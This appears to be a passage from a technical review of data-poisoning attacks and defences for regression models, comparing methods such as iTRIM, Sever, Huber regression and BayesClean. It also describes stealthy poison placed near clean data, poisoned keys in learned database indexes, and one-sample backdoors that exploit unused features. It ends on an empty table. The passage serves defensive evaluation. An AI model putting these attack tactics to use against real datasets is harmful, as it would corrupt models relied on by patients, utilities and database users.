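Lin and colleagues report that, at ratios from 0.1 to 0.4, their method had the lowest test MSE in every case except Flip and additive poison on DERMS. In those cases, iTRIM had a lower test MSE even though it discarded more clean samples. The results without poison help to explain why. Each cell gives the number of clean samples discarded and the test MSE multiplied by 100.

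| Data | Clean samples | New method | iTRIM | Sever | Oracle MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 8,000 | 253; 0.470 | 0; 0.449 | 6,072; 0.468 | 0.449 |
| DERMS | 8,800 | 379; 1.025 | 652; 1.055 | 6,680; 1.159 | 1.160 |
| Appliances | 9,800 | 101; 0.695 | 377; 0.723 | 7,442; 0.747 | 0.681 |
| Power plant | 9,000 | 31; 0.339 | 0; 0.338 | 6,831; 0.344 | 0.338 |

Sever discarded about 76% of every dataset, yet its error was never more than 10% above the oracle's. These datasets contain far more samples than are needed to fit the model, so test MSE is a poor measure of how many clean samples a defence discards. Discarding the same share of a few hundred patient records, rather than 8,000 grid simulations, could ruin the model.

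It also matters which samples a defence discards. On Stability, the new method lost only 253 samples, but its error rose slightly more than that of Sever, which lost 6,072. The 253 may have been unusual cases that the model needed, though a single run can't rule out chance. On DERMS, by contrast, discarding clean samples improved the model, and the oracle had the highest error of all. The oracle is therefore a useful reference, but a defence can do better. Similarly, when Diakonikolas and colleagues added only a little poison to their drug-discovery data, every defence they tested gave a lower error than training on the original data, apparently because the defences also removed a few natural outliers.

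### Faults in the comparison

Some attacks were easy to detect without a model. The range check that detects an additive shift of 2 would match the new method's near-perfect score and beat iTRIM's. If the permitted range for Flip was 0 to 1, as in its original tests, a defender could find nearly all the poisoned labels by listing those equal to 0 or 1, unless many genuine labels also have those values.

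Giving the attacker the defender's exact training data helps an optimised attack, but it makes Flip easier to spot, because a search for repeated features would reveal every poisoned copy along with its clean original. Müller and colleagues avoided this by giving the attacker separate data.

Sever was at a disadvantage because it needs an estimate of the poison ratio, which Lin and colleagues left at the default of 0.3 in every test. They argued that this made the comparison fair to methods that aren't given the ratio. They note that Sever's error drops in several cases when the true ratio is also 0.3. With the default, Sever seems to have removed 30% of the remaining samples in each of four rounds, since that would total 76%, the share it discarded from every clean dataset. At a ratio of 0.1, the setting Diakonikolas and colleagues used would discard only about 19%. The comparison therefore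 shows how Sever performs with a poor setting, and doesn't establish that the new method is better than a well-tuned Sever.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made a similar choice in their own comparison, where TRIM, Sever and Proda rejected 40% of the data at every poison ratio from 0 to 45%. With 10% poison, this discards at least a third of the clean samples. With 45% poison, at least 8% of the remaining data is poisoned, even if every rejected sample was poisoned too.

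The preprint by Lin and colleagues reports no repeated runs or error ranges, although the choice of training samples, the noise and the 200 random features all vary by chance. On the power plant dataset, the new method's recall under noise was 33.3%, 25.2%, 53.1% and 43.9% as the ratio rose from 0.1 to 0.4. These changes follow no smooth trend, so some are probably due to chance in a single run. Small differences in test MSE, such as 0.339 against 0.338, are not meaningful without repeated runs. iTRIM's failure at 40% Flip is more convincing because its recall fell on all four datasets.

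They also leave out a model trained on the poisoned data with no defence. Without it, a reader can't tell how much damage an attack did, or whether a defence made it worse.

### Designing a fairer test

A fairer test would start with attacks that simple checks can't catch. Additive shifts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would be harder to find, and a shift of 0.1 is only 1.5 times the typical clean error on Stability. The attacker should build Flip and optimised poison from separate data, and choose some labels inside the permitted range instead of at its ends. The tester should still run the range check, the search for labels at the ends of the range and the search for repeated features, and report their precision and recall alongside those of the other defences.

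It also matters whether the data are scaled before or after poisoning. Lin and colleagues scaled the labels before adding the poison, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scaled theirs using only clean training data. A real defender has to scale data that may already be poisoned. If additive poison stretches the labels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 3, rescaling divides every error by 3 and every squared error by 9. A fixed threshold such as iTRIM's 0.001 then allows squared errors nine times as large on the original scale. The tester should therefore poison the data first and let each defence do its own scaling.

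Defences that need a poison ratio should be tested with several, such as the true ratio, half of it and double it. Reporting all three results would show how well the method can work and how much a wrong ratio harms it. Defences that set the number of flagged samples automatically should also rank all the samples by suspicion. The new method can do this with its weights before rounding, and iTRIM with its squared residuals. The tester can then compare precision at the same number of flagged samples, which would have prevented the confusion over noise on Stability. Measuring the test MSE after discarding the same number of samples at random would also help, because it separates the harm of having less data from the benefit of removing the right samples.

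For the benefit to predictions, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the "defence gain", the percentage by which a defence lowers the test error compared with no defence:

gain = 100 × (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence

If poison raises the MSE to 0.020, a defence that lowers it to 0.015 has a gain of 25%, while one that raises it to 0.025 has a gain of −25%. The gain is less informative when the undefended error is very large. Additive poison at a ratio of 0.4 and a shift of 2 would give an undefended MSE of about 0.64. Two defences with MSEs of 0.005 and 0.010 would then have gains of 99.2% and 98.4%, although the second has twice the MSE of the first. Also reporting the error as a multiple of the oracle's would show this difference.

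Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged their results over ten random splits of the data. Ten is a reasonable minimum if the tester also reports how much the results varied and generates new poison for each split. All the defences should use the same splits, features and type of model, so that only the defence differs. Results from separate studies are hard to compare even when the data have the same source. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues kept 16 features of the appliance data, for example, while Lin and colleagues kept 28.

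Each defence should also be tested against attacks tuned to defeat it. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned their attack once to defeat the competing methods and once to do as much damage as possible to Sever. They found that most of the competing methods did worse than a model with no defence. On the drug-discovery data with 10% poison, Sever had an MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without poison. Lin and colleagues did not tune any attack against their own method. The earlier examples suggest starting with poisoned samples that have high leverage, or with a few extreme labels that make many milder ones harder to detect.

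## When half or more of the data is poisoned

Suppose four of the eight labels are still 0 and the other four have been poisoned to 2. The least-squares constant is then 1 and every squared residual is 1, so the weights in the method of Lin and colleagues never change. TRIM can move away from 1 if its random starting subset is uneven, ending at 0 if it starts with three 0s and at 2 if it starts with three 2s. Both answers fit the four kept samples perfectly, so the loss can't be used to tell which is right.

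More data of the same sort wouldn't help to tell which half is clean, but *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) suggests that a method could still narrow the possibilities to two.

### Returning a list of candidates

A list-decodable method returns several candidate models and succeeds if at least one of them is close to the truth. For the eight labels, the list would be 0 and 2. If a share q of the data is clean, the list needs about 1/q entries, because the attacker can divide the poison into groups that are each as large and as plausible as the clean one. If a tenth of the data is clean, the list needs about ten entries.

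Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, gave the first polynomial-time method for doing this with linear regression. The poisoned samples can have any features and labels, but the method makes four assumptions about the rest:

- The defender knows q.
- The true relation is linear.
- The noise in the clean labels is much smaller than q, on a scale where the true weights have a total length of at most 1.
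- The clean features are "anti-concentrated", which means that two different linear models can agree on only a small share of the clean samples.

The list then has a 99% chance of containing a model whose weights are within about ζ/q + η of the true ones, where ζ is the standard deviation of the noise and η is a precision the defender chooses.

A simple case shows why the last assumption matters. Suppose the data divide into groups that each make up at least a share q of the total, and a different linear model fits each group exactly. There are at most 1/q groups, so at least one contains a share q or more of the clean samples. That group's model agrees with the true model on those samples. If two different models can't agree on that many clean samples, the group's model must be the true one. Poisoned data rarely divide into such groups, so the full method considers many overlapping groups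 and uses all the samples as evenly as possible.

Yes-or-no features can break this assumption. Suppose there are 20 features, each a random 0 or 1, and the true label equals the first feature. The attacker injects an equal number of samples whose label is the opposite of their first feature. The labels in the combined data are now unrelated to any feature. For each of the 20 features, about half of the samples have a label equal to that feature. These halves overlap, and each looks exactly like clean data, so the list needs at least 20 entries. Karmalkar and colleagues prove that, with such features, no method can guarantee success with a list shorter than the number of features. Real datasets often contain many yes-or-no features, as the warfarin records do.

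The method is also far too slow to use. For normally distributed features, its running time is (d/q) raised to a power of order 1/q⁸, where d is the number of features and q is the fraction of the data that is clean. When half of the data is clean, 1/q⁸ is already 256.

In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) give evidence that much faster methods don't exist. They studied algorithms that use the data only through averages, as many standard techniques do. To get a reasonably accurate answer, such an algorithm needs averages so precise that the number of samples needed to estimate them grows roughly as d raised to a power of order 1/√q. With unlimited computing time, a number of samples proportional to d/q³ would be enough. They also show that, with many features and a list of reasonable length, the error in the weights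 can't be much smaller than the label noise divided by q.

The problem is easier if the defender knows where each sample came from. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the data arrive in batches from different sources and that a minority of the sources are entirely clean. Its method then runs in polynomial time, even if each source supplies far fewer samples than there are features. If each source supplies more samples than there are features, the defender can fit a model to each source and compare the models. An hourly electricity meter produces about 720 readings a month, so a utility could do this. However, the theory assumes that all clean sources follow the same relation, and different households may not.

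A less capable attacker also makes the problem easier. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) proves that Huber regression can find the true model even when most labels are wrong, if the errors don't depend on the features. For features that aren't normally distributed, the proof also requires errors to be equally likely to be positive or negative. Noise corruption meets both conditions, but additive poison is always positive and shifts the whole fit. Huber regression also needs more data when more labels are wrong. The paper's error bound is about the same for 10,000 samples of which a tenth are clean as for 100 clean samples.

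### A smoother curve

Lin and colleagues treat the two models their method returns as the list of candidates. When the poison ratio is 0.5 or higher, they also search for a better λ and use ten trusted samples to choose between the two models.

They use a dataset with one feature to show why λ matters. They drew 10,000 noisy samples from a curve and trained on 8,000 of them plus 8,000 Flip samples. With the usual λ of 0.01, the method divided the data into alternating stretches, and the fitted curve jumped back and forth between the clean and poisoned samples. Its test MSE was 27.79 (multiplied by 100, like their other figures), a typical error of about half the range of the labels.

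A curve that jumps between the clean samples and the poison scores well because, wherever it follows one, it is far from the other. If a flexible curve can follow either group independently in each of ten stretches, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 divisions have similar scores, but only two separate clean from poisoned samples throughout. A larger λ penalises these jumps more heavily. With λ = 55 for the division and 0.01 for the final fit, the test MSE fell to 0.093, close to the oracle's 0.085.

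This works if the true relation is smoother than the curves that switch between clean and poisoned samples. Flip helps the defender here, because its labels jump from one end of the range to the other where the true label crosses the midpoint. An attacker could choose smoother poison. Suppose electricity demand is high on cold and hot days and lowest in between, so that the clean labels form a V:

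y = 0.5 + |x − 0.5|

The attacker injects the mirror image, 0.5 − |x − 0.5|, which touches the V at its lowest point. Together, the straight lines y = x and y = 1 − x now pass through all the data, and each fits clean samples on one half of the range and poisoned samples on the other. The lines are smoother than the true relation, so a large λ favours them. Each has a test MSE of 0.167 on evenly spread clean samples, while a model fitted to all the data without a defence would predict 0.5 everywhere and have an MSE of 0.083. Using trusted samples to choose between the lines doesn't help, because each is wrong on half of the range.

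### What ten trusted samples can settle

Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing between m candidates takes a number of trusted samples proportional to log(m), so a few can be enough for a short list. One trusted label near 0 is enough to choose 0 over 2. The choice is less reliable when the candidates are close together. If two constants differ by the typical error of a clean label, and one of them is right, choosing with ten trusted samples gives the wrong one about 6% of the time. This mistake does little harm because the candidates are nearly the same.

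At a poison ratio of 0.5, Lin and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 10, 50 and 100. This produced eight models, two for each λ, and they used the trusted samples to choose among them. The table gives the test MSEs, multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Data | iTRIM | Huber | Sever | New method, λ = 0.01 | New method, λ tuned | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Stability | 28.48 | 9.39 | 23.50 | 3.16 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
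| Flip | DERMS | 51.39 | 18.20 | 65.89 | 25.01 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Flip | Appliances | 29.35 | 21.35 | 58.46 | 8.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Flip | Power plant | 32.31 | 12.10 | 29.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Optimised | Stability | 27.41 | 10.44 | 23.33 | 1.83 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| Optimised | DERMS | 52.17 | 18.92 | 62.74 | 2.39 | 1.62 | 1.16 |
| Optimised | Appliances | 47.97 | 21.41 | 44.46 | 22.51 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
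| Optimised | Power plant | 43.93 | 12.74 | 37.66 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Additive | Stability | 148.2 | 102.9 | 0.49 | 127.2 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Additive | DERMS | 251.0 | 99.07 | 158.0 | 7.89 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Additive | Appliances | 208.3 | 103.0 | 179.3 | 139.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Additive | Power plant | 330.1 | 100.8 | 171.9 | 56.6 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Sever's MSE of 0.49 for additive poison on Stability is probably a misprint. Its MSE for noise on the same data is printed as 180, so the two figures seem to be swapped. Apart from that 180, every method came within about 0.1 of the oracle under noise.

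With λ tuned, the new method almost matched the oracle against additive poison. It did worst against the optimised attack on Stability, where its MSE was 3.4 times the oracle's. Without tuning, it was sometimes useless. On Appliances, its MSE was 139.0, so its predictions were typically off by more than the whole range of clean labels.

The comparison is lopsided because Lin and colleagues show tuned results only for their own method. They say that the other methods were either insensitive to λ or still unsatisfactory, but give no figures. The best λ also depended on the attack. On Stability, it was 10 for Flip, 0.1 for the optimised attack and 100 for additive poison. A defender who doesn't know the attack can find the right value only with trusted samples, so the defence depends heavily on them.

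It would be useful to compare the new method with a simpler defence that also has the ten trusted samples. Additive poison at this ratio raises Huber regression's predictions by about 1. A defence could estimate this shift from the average residual on the trusted samples and subtract it from the predictions, which would lower the MSE on Stability from 102.9 to roughly 3. The new method's 0.47 is still much better, but by a far smaller margin than in the table.

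### Ratios from 0.6 to 0.9

Once the poison is a clear majority, residuals again help distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones, but the poisoned samples now have the smaller residuals. A method can separate the two groups and use the trusted samples to decide which is clean. Smoothness matters less here, and the values of λ Lin and colleagues chose for their method were between 0.001 and 0.1. They gave iTRIM and Sever two candidate models and a search for λ, which makes this comparison fairer than the one at a poisoning ratio of 0.5. They left out Flip, which can't exceed that ratio.

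Against the optimised attack, iTRIM usually had higher precision and the new method higher recall. Precision is misleading at these ratios because flagging every sample at a ratio of 0.9 gives 90% precision and 100% recall. Calculating what each method kept is more useful, and the table does this for the optimised attack at 0.9, with precision and recall in per cent.

| Data | New method, precision / recall | Clean and poisoned samples kept | iTRIM, precision / recall | Clean and poisoned samples kept |
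|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 91.5 / 99.4 | 1,350 and 430 | 95.2 / 71.4 | 5,410 and 20,590 |
| DERMS | 97.0 / 95.3 | 6,470 and 3,720 | 99.9 / 94.0 | 8,730 and 4,750 |
| Appliances | 99.9 / 99.2 | 9,710 and 710 | 100 / 99.2 | 9,800 and 710 |
| Power plant | 94.5 / 98.9 | 4,340 and 890 | 99.0 / 90.2 | 8,260 and 7,940 |

On Stability, the new method discarded 83% of the clean samples, and 24% of what it kept was still poisoned, compared with 79% of what iTRIM kept. The new method had a lower test MSE than iTRIM on Stability and the power plant data, but a higher one on DERMS and Appliances. Lin and colleagues attribute this to model misspecification, because the errors on those two datasets follow patterns over time that the model can't express. The difference may have a simpler explanation. The table shows that on DERMS and Appliances, both methods kept nearly the same proportion of poison,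 and iTRIM kept more clean samples.

Against additive poison, the new method had almost perfect precision and recall and the lowest test MSE on all four datasets. iTRIM's recall was between 94% and 99%, but the poisoned samples it missed could still make up a large share of the data it kept. On Appliances at a poisoning ratio of 0.9, the attacker altered 8,820 labels and left 980 clean. iTRIM missed 4.2% of the altered ones, or about 370, so more than a quarter of the samples it kept were poisoned.

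Under noise, Huber regression had the lowest test MSE on Appliances, iTRIM on DERMS, and the new method on the other two datasets. Huber regression's good result fits the theory of d'Orsi and colleagues, because this noise is symmetric and unrelated to the features.

### When to give up on the dataset

Poison ratios this high are rarer than the literature on electricity grids suggests. The ratio of up to 0.7 that Lin and colleagues take from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is the share of meters the attacker controls. The attack lasted three months of a two-year training period, so at most about 9% of the readings were false. The poison ratio would reach 0.7 only if the utility trained its model on just those three months. It is more plausible for most of the data to be poisoned when one flaw affects most of the sensors throughout the training period, or when anyone can submit records. In the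 second case, an attacker needs nine false records for every genuine one to reach a ratio of 0.9, which a limit on submissions might prevent.

If most of the data is poisoned and the defender has no trusted samples or other outside knowledge, the defender should discard the dataset, because no calculation can show which candidate model is right. If the defender knows which devices the attacker compromised, removing all readings from those devices is safer than relying on residuals.

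If the defender has trusted samples, the choice between recovering the clean data and collecting new data depends on how many trusted samples there are and how the attacker poisoned the data. Tampering leaves fewer clean samples to recover than injection does, because it alters existing samples instead of adding new ones. If the attacker tampered with 90% of 8,000 samples, only 800 clean ones remain, and collecting new data may be easier than finding them.

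The defender may also have enough trusted samples to do without the untrusted data. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler problem of estimating the average of normally distributed data with d features. For an error of ε, their method needs a number of trusted samples proportional to log²(1/q)/ε⁴, while averaging the trusted samples alone needs a number proportional to d/ε². The untrusted data therefore reduce the need for trusted samples only when there are many features and the defender can accept a fairly large error. No comparable formula covers the curved relations in Lin and colleagues' tests, but a defender can compare the recovered model with one trained only on trusted samples, using other trusted samples that weren't used to train or choose either model. The poisoned dataset is worth keeping only if the recovered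 model is clearly better.

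## Poison that lies close to the clean data

A minority of poisoned samples can be as hard to find as a majority if the attacker places them among the clean ones. Most of the attacks so far push labels or features to the limits of the permitted range, which makes the poison easier to spot. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built an attack that does less damage in order to be harder to detect, and tested five existing defences against it.

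### Trading damage for stealth

Their attacker chooses the poisoned samples that maximise

d × (validation error of the trained model) − (1 − d) × R

Here R measures how conspicuous the poison is, and d is a weight between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this weight α, but other studies use α for the ratio of poisoned to clean samples.) At d = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. At d = 0.1, staying hidden counts nine times as much as damage. Damage and R have different scales, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues first divide each by a reference value. Without this step, the poison in their synthetic example jumped from far outside the clean data to well inside it when d fell from 1 to 0.6.

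R depends on the line fitted to the clean data and on σ, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. For a single poisoned sample at a vertical distance e from that line,

R = ¼ (e − σ)² (e + σ)²

R is 0.25σ⁴ on the line, zero at a distance of σ, and 2.25σ⁴ at 2σ. The formula therefore penalises samples that are not at a distance of σ, although the paper's text says it penalises samples near that distance. An attacker who wants to hide the poison puts it about one standard deviation from the line, where there are plenty of clean samples. Poison exactly on the line would do no damage.

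Poison that lies close to the clean data also does less damage. If the model is a constant and the attacker places 10% of the samples one standard deviation (σ) too high, the constant rises by 0.1σ and the test MSE by only 1%. With 45% poison, the test MSE rises by about 20%. The attack therefore suits someone who can easily poison many samples.

### The tests

| Data | Training samples | Features | Trusted samples for DUTI | Models attacked |
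|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | 101 | Linear, neural network |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 | Linear, neural network |
| Boston housing | 253 | 13 | 8 | Linear |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 | Linear |

The defences were TRIM, Huber regression, Sever, Proda and DUTI, which uses a small trusted set to find the training samples that most affect the model's errors. The models had no regularisation, because cross-validation on clean data had chosen a λ close to zero.

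Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the attack as injection, but their algorithms overwrite clean samples. The batch sizes confirm this. On the loan data, the attacker poisoned up to six batches of 252 samples, or 45% of the 3,361 samples. At that ratio, even a perfect defence would have only 55% of the original samples left.

### When a defence does harm

The defence gain is negative if a defence makes predictions worse, which can happen even if the defender knows exactly how many samples are poisoned. Suppose the six clean labels are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker adds two labels of 1. The oracle predicts a constant 0, and the undefended model predicts a constant 0.25. On new clean samples with the same distribution, the undefended model has a test MSE of 1.729 and the oracle has 1.667.

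A defender who runs TRIM and discards two samples gets the lowest loss by keeping 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. This keeps both poisoned labels and discards the two lowest clean ones. The constant rises to 0.83 and the test MSE to 2.361, so the gain is

100 × (1.729 − 2.361) / 1.729 ≈ −37%

TRIM can instead stop at a solution that discards −2 and 2. The constant is then 0.33, which is still worse than the result with no defence.

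Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same pattern. In one synthetic example, where they only limited how extreme the poison could be, TRIM rejected several clean samples and none of the poisoned ones. On the real data, most defences had a negative gain when d was 0.1. Huber regression did poorly at every setting of d, except on the appliance data.

Some defences also failed against the conspicuous attack, with d = 1. They helped at low poison ratios, such as below 15%, but made predictions worse at higher ones. TRIM, Sever and Proda generally followed this pattern. Without a defence, the neural networks had larger errors than the linear models, and on the loan data the defences helped them less.

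Some of these failures come from making TRIM, Sever and Proda reject 40% of the data whatever the poisoning ratio, which does unnecessary harm when there is little poison or the poison is nearly harmless. This can't explain all of the failures, because rejecting 40% of the data is more than enough to remove all the poison when the ratio is 25%. A defence that still left the model badly wrong at that ratio must have rejected many clean samples in place of poisoned ones.

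### How clean samples end up with the larger errors

Suppose the clean labels have an average of 0 and a variance of s², and the attacker sets a share ε of all the labels to δ. The fitted constant is εδ. The average squared residual is then

s² + ε²δ² for the clean samples, and (1 − ε)²δ² for the poisoned ones

The clean samples have larger residuals because of their natural spread and because the fit has moved away from them. The two averages are equal when

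ε = ½ (1 − s²/δ²)

| Distance of the poison from the clean average (δ/s) | Poison ratio at which the errors are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.41 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 48% |

Above this ratio, the poisoned samples fit better than the clean ones on average. When the poison lies one standard deviation away, even a single poisoned sample fits better. High leverage lowers the ratio further. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the clean samples had no spread, yet the errors became equal when a third of the samples were poisoned.

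The doctoral thesis *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024) introduces the term "poisonability" for finding the number of poisoned samples at which the two averages become equal, and determines this number for linear regression. A defender could use such a calculation to judge whether ranking residuals is worthwhile.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test the method of Lin and colleagues, which searches for the division whose two parts disagree most. That method probably has the same weakness, because its first step moves samples with below-average squared residuals towards the part presumed clean. Once the ratio passes the value in the table, the poison's squared residuals are below average, so this step moves the poison towards that part too.

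### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence of their own, BayesClean, which needs neither a poison ratio nor trusted samples. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which estimates a range of plausible weights for the model instead of a single best set. BayesClean has four steps:

1. Estimate from the data how noisy the labels are and how large the weights are likely to be.
2. Calculate the average of the plausible weights, which gives the same predictions as a ridge regression, and how uncertain each weight is.
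3. For every training sample, calculate the prediction μ and the predictive variance. This is the variance of the label noise plus the uncertainty that comes from the weights.
4. Keep the samples whose labels lie close to μ, flag those further away for inspection, and reject the rest.

The defender keeps labels within c₁τ of the prediction and rejects those beyond c₂τ, where τ is the predictive standard deviation. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set c₁ to 0.5 and c₂ to 1.5 for every dataset and poison ratio.

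Suppose the prediction for a sample is 0.5, the noise variance is 0.036 and the weights add 0.004. The predictive variance is 0.04, so τ = 0.2. BayesClean keeps the sample if its label is between 0.4 and 0.6, rejects it if the label is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and flags it otherwise.

The printed rule does something else. It keeps a sample if

|y| ≤ |μ + c₁τ|

In the example, this keeps every label between −0.6 and 0.6, including a label of 0, which is 2.5 standard deviations too low. If the prediction is −0.5 instead, the rule keeps only labels between −0.4 and 0.4. It then rejects a label of −0.5, which matches the prediction exactly. Negative labels are common in these experiments, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescaled the data around the clean average. The text describes an interval around the mean prediction, so the intended rule is almost certainly

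|y − μ| ≤ c₁τ

The paper doesn't make clear which version produced the results. Anyone implementing BayesClean should use the second.

### How much data the band discards

In their experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rejected the flagged samples, so c₂ had no effect. BayesClean doesn't need a poison ratio, but under the intended rule, c₁ = 0.5 keeps only the samples within a band of half a standard deviation on either side. If the errors are normally distributed, this would discard about 62% of a dataset with no poison in it. On the Boston housing data, about 97 samples would remain for a model with 13 features.

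BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, including when the attacker tried to hide. Its gain was steadier than theirs and sometimes increased with the poison ratio. In the synthetic example where TRIM started missing poisoned samples at about 24%, BayesClean still filtered them out at higher ratios. At low ratios and against conspicuous poison, BayesClean did about as well as the others. DUTI also performed well, except on Boston housing, where it had only eight trusted samples. On the neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, although some gains were negative.

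The comparison may favour BayesClean at high ratios because the other methods could reject only 40% of the data. A fairer test would let TRIM discard as many samples as BayesClean does.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute the advantage to the predictive variance, which grows as poison increases the model's errors. But a wider band accepts more poison as well as more clean samples, and its centre still moves with the poisoned fit. Poison close to the clean data can even narrow the band. The table gives three examples for a constant fitted to many samples. The clean labels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the poisoned labels all have the same value.

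| Poisoned label | Poison ratio | Constant without defence | Labels kept | Constant after BayesClean | Defence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 | −0.02 to 1.22 | 0.53 | 6% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.78 | 0.28 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 0.32 | −0.09 to 0.72 | 0.59 | −23% |

In the first two rows, BayesClean removes all the poison but barely improves the model. The clean samples it keeps lie around the shifted prediction, so their average is too high. In the third row, the poisoned labels fall just inside the band, and the defence removes most of the clean samples while keeping all the poison. Real poison would be more spread out than in this simplified case, but the example shows that a low rate of missed poison doesn't guarantee an accurate model.

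### Poisoned keys in a database index

In some regression problems, the most damaging poison has small residuals even when the attacker doesn't try to hide it. One example is a learned index, which a database uses to find records quickly. The records are sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and a regression line predicts each key's position in the list. The database searches around the predicted position, so a larger error means a slower search.

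In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) studied an attacker who inserts keys. Each inserted key moves every larger key one place along the list, which changes the labels of clean samples. They proved that a single inserted key always does the most damage when it is placed right next to a genuine one.

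Their example has seven keys: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. Inserting key 12 does the most damage, raising the MSE from 0.128 to 0.298 by moving five genuine keys up one position. After the attack, the fitted line predicts position 3.004 for key 12, whose actual position is 3. This is the smallest residual of the eight keys, and the genuine keys have residuals between 0.23 and 0.83. A defence that discarded the worst-fitting key would remove the genuine key 11.

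With larger sets of keys, inserting poison keys equal to 4% of the number of genuine keys (a poison ratio of 3.8%) raised the MSE by up to ten times. At 20% (a ratio of 16.7%), lookups took up to 1.6 times as long. Keys inserted at random barely slowed lookups. Sato and colleagues argue that Huber regression and RANSAC would work poorly because the poison keys are not outliers, but they did not test either method.

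They instead give defenders a quick way to calculate an upper limit on the MSE that any attack with a given number of inserted keys can cause. In their main tests, this limit was on average only 3% above the MSE that a standard attack reached. An operator who can tolerate a tenfold increase in MSE could use this limit to decide how many new keys to accept before checking or rebuilding the index.

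### Backdoors in regression

A backdoor is poison that makes a model predict wrongly only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Other predictions stay nearly the same, so measuring test MSE does little to reveal the backdoor.

Simonov's master's thesis, *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (2024), used combinations of ordinary feature values as triggers. The attacker picks a region of the data, such as patients within certain ranges of age and weight, and raises the labels of some training samples there. On the warfarin data, the strongest version of the attack produced an MSE of up to 0.3 inside the region, while the MSE on clean data stayed below 0.02.

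Simonov tried to find the altered samples using studentised residuals. These divide each residual by its expected size, allowing for the fact that a sample with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself:

t = residual / √(MSE × (1 − leverage))

The defender flags a sample if t is above 3 or below −3. In the example of the line through the origin, with ten clean samples at (0.5, 0.5) and one poisoned sample at (1, 0), the poisoned sample has a t of −3.16, so the defender catches it. If the attacker adds a second identical sample, both have a t of −1.98 and the defender flags neither. This happens because the second sample pulls the line further towards the poison and raises the MSE in the denominator.

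Detection weakened in the same way on the warfarin data. Simonov measured it by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. The score fell from 0.98 at a poison ratio of 2.9% to 0.79 at 3.6% and 0.70 at 6.9%. On house prices it fell more slowly, from 0.97 at 3.4% to 0.87 at 6.4%. Simonov attributes this to the model learning from the altered samples, which makes them look less unusual as their number grows. He also warns that removing every sample in the trigger region would leave the model with little to learn from there.

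A single sample can be enough to poison a model if it uses a feature that the clean data do not. Suppose a dosing dataset has a column for a drug that none of the patients takes. An attacker adds one record with a 1 in that column, 0 in all the others, and the maximum dose as its label. Without regularisation, least squares can fit this record with a residual of 0 by changing only the weight of the unused column, so predictions for patients who don't take the drug stay the same. But the model will recommend far too high a dose for a patient who does.

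*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker who knows no individual training record can plant a backdoor in linear regression with one sample. If the clean data don't vary at all in the direction the attacker uses, the poison doesn't change the model's predictions on clean data. The paper doesn't study whether a defender could detect the sample. In the dosing example, residuals wouldn't reveal the poisoned record, but a search for columns that are nonzero in only one record would find it immediately.

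*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves for kernel ridge regression that poison placed very close to clean samples can remain effective yet be invisible to spectral tests, which look for unusual curvature in how the model responds to its inputs. This result doesn't rule out detection by residuals. A near-copy with a very different label contradicts the clean sample beside it, as Flip's copies do, so a sufficiently smooth model can't fit both.

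A defender can also examine the trained model for a backdoor instead of searching the data. Methods designed for classifiers don't transfer easily, because a regression model has infinitely many possible outputs that an attacker could target. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) presents DRMGuard, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a neural network that predicts numbers from images. It worked against several attacks on four datasets. DRMGuard can identify a network that shouldn't be used, but an analyst would still have to find the poisoned samples before training a replacement on the same data.

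## Checking a division when nobody knows which samples are poisoned

A defender cleaning real data can't calculate precision or recall, and a low error on held-back data means little if those data may be poisoned too. The defender can still check how many samples the method flags in clean data, whether the flagged samples have a natural cause, whether the cleaned model agrees with trusted samples, and whether the flagged samples come from the same source.

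### False alarms on clean data

A defence that flags 4% of a dataset hasn't necessarily found any poison, because it may flag 4% of any dataset, even a clean one. The table shows the results when Lin and colleagues ran three defences on unpoisoned data. The first figure in each pair is the share of samples discarded, and the second is the change in test MSE compared with a model trained on all the data.

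| Data | New method | iTRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
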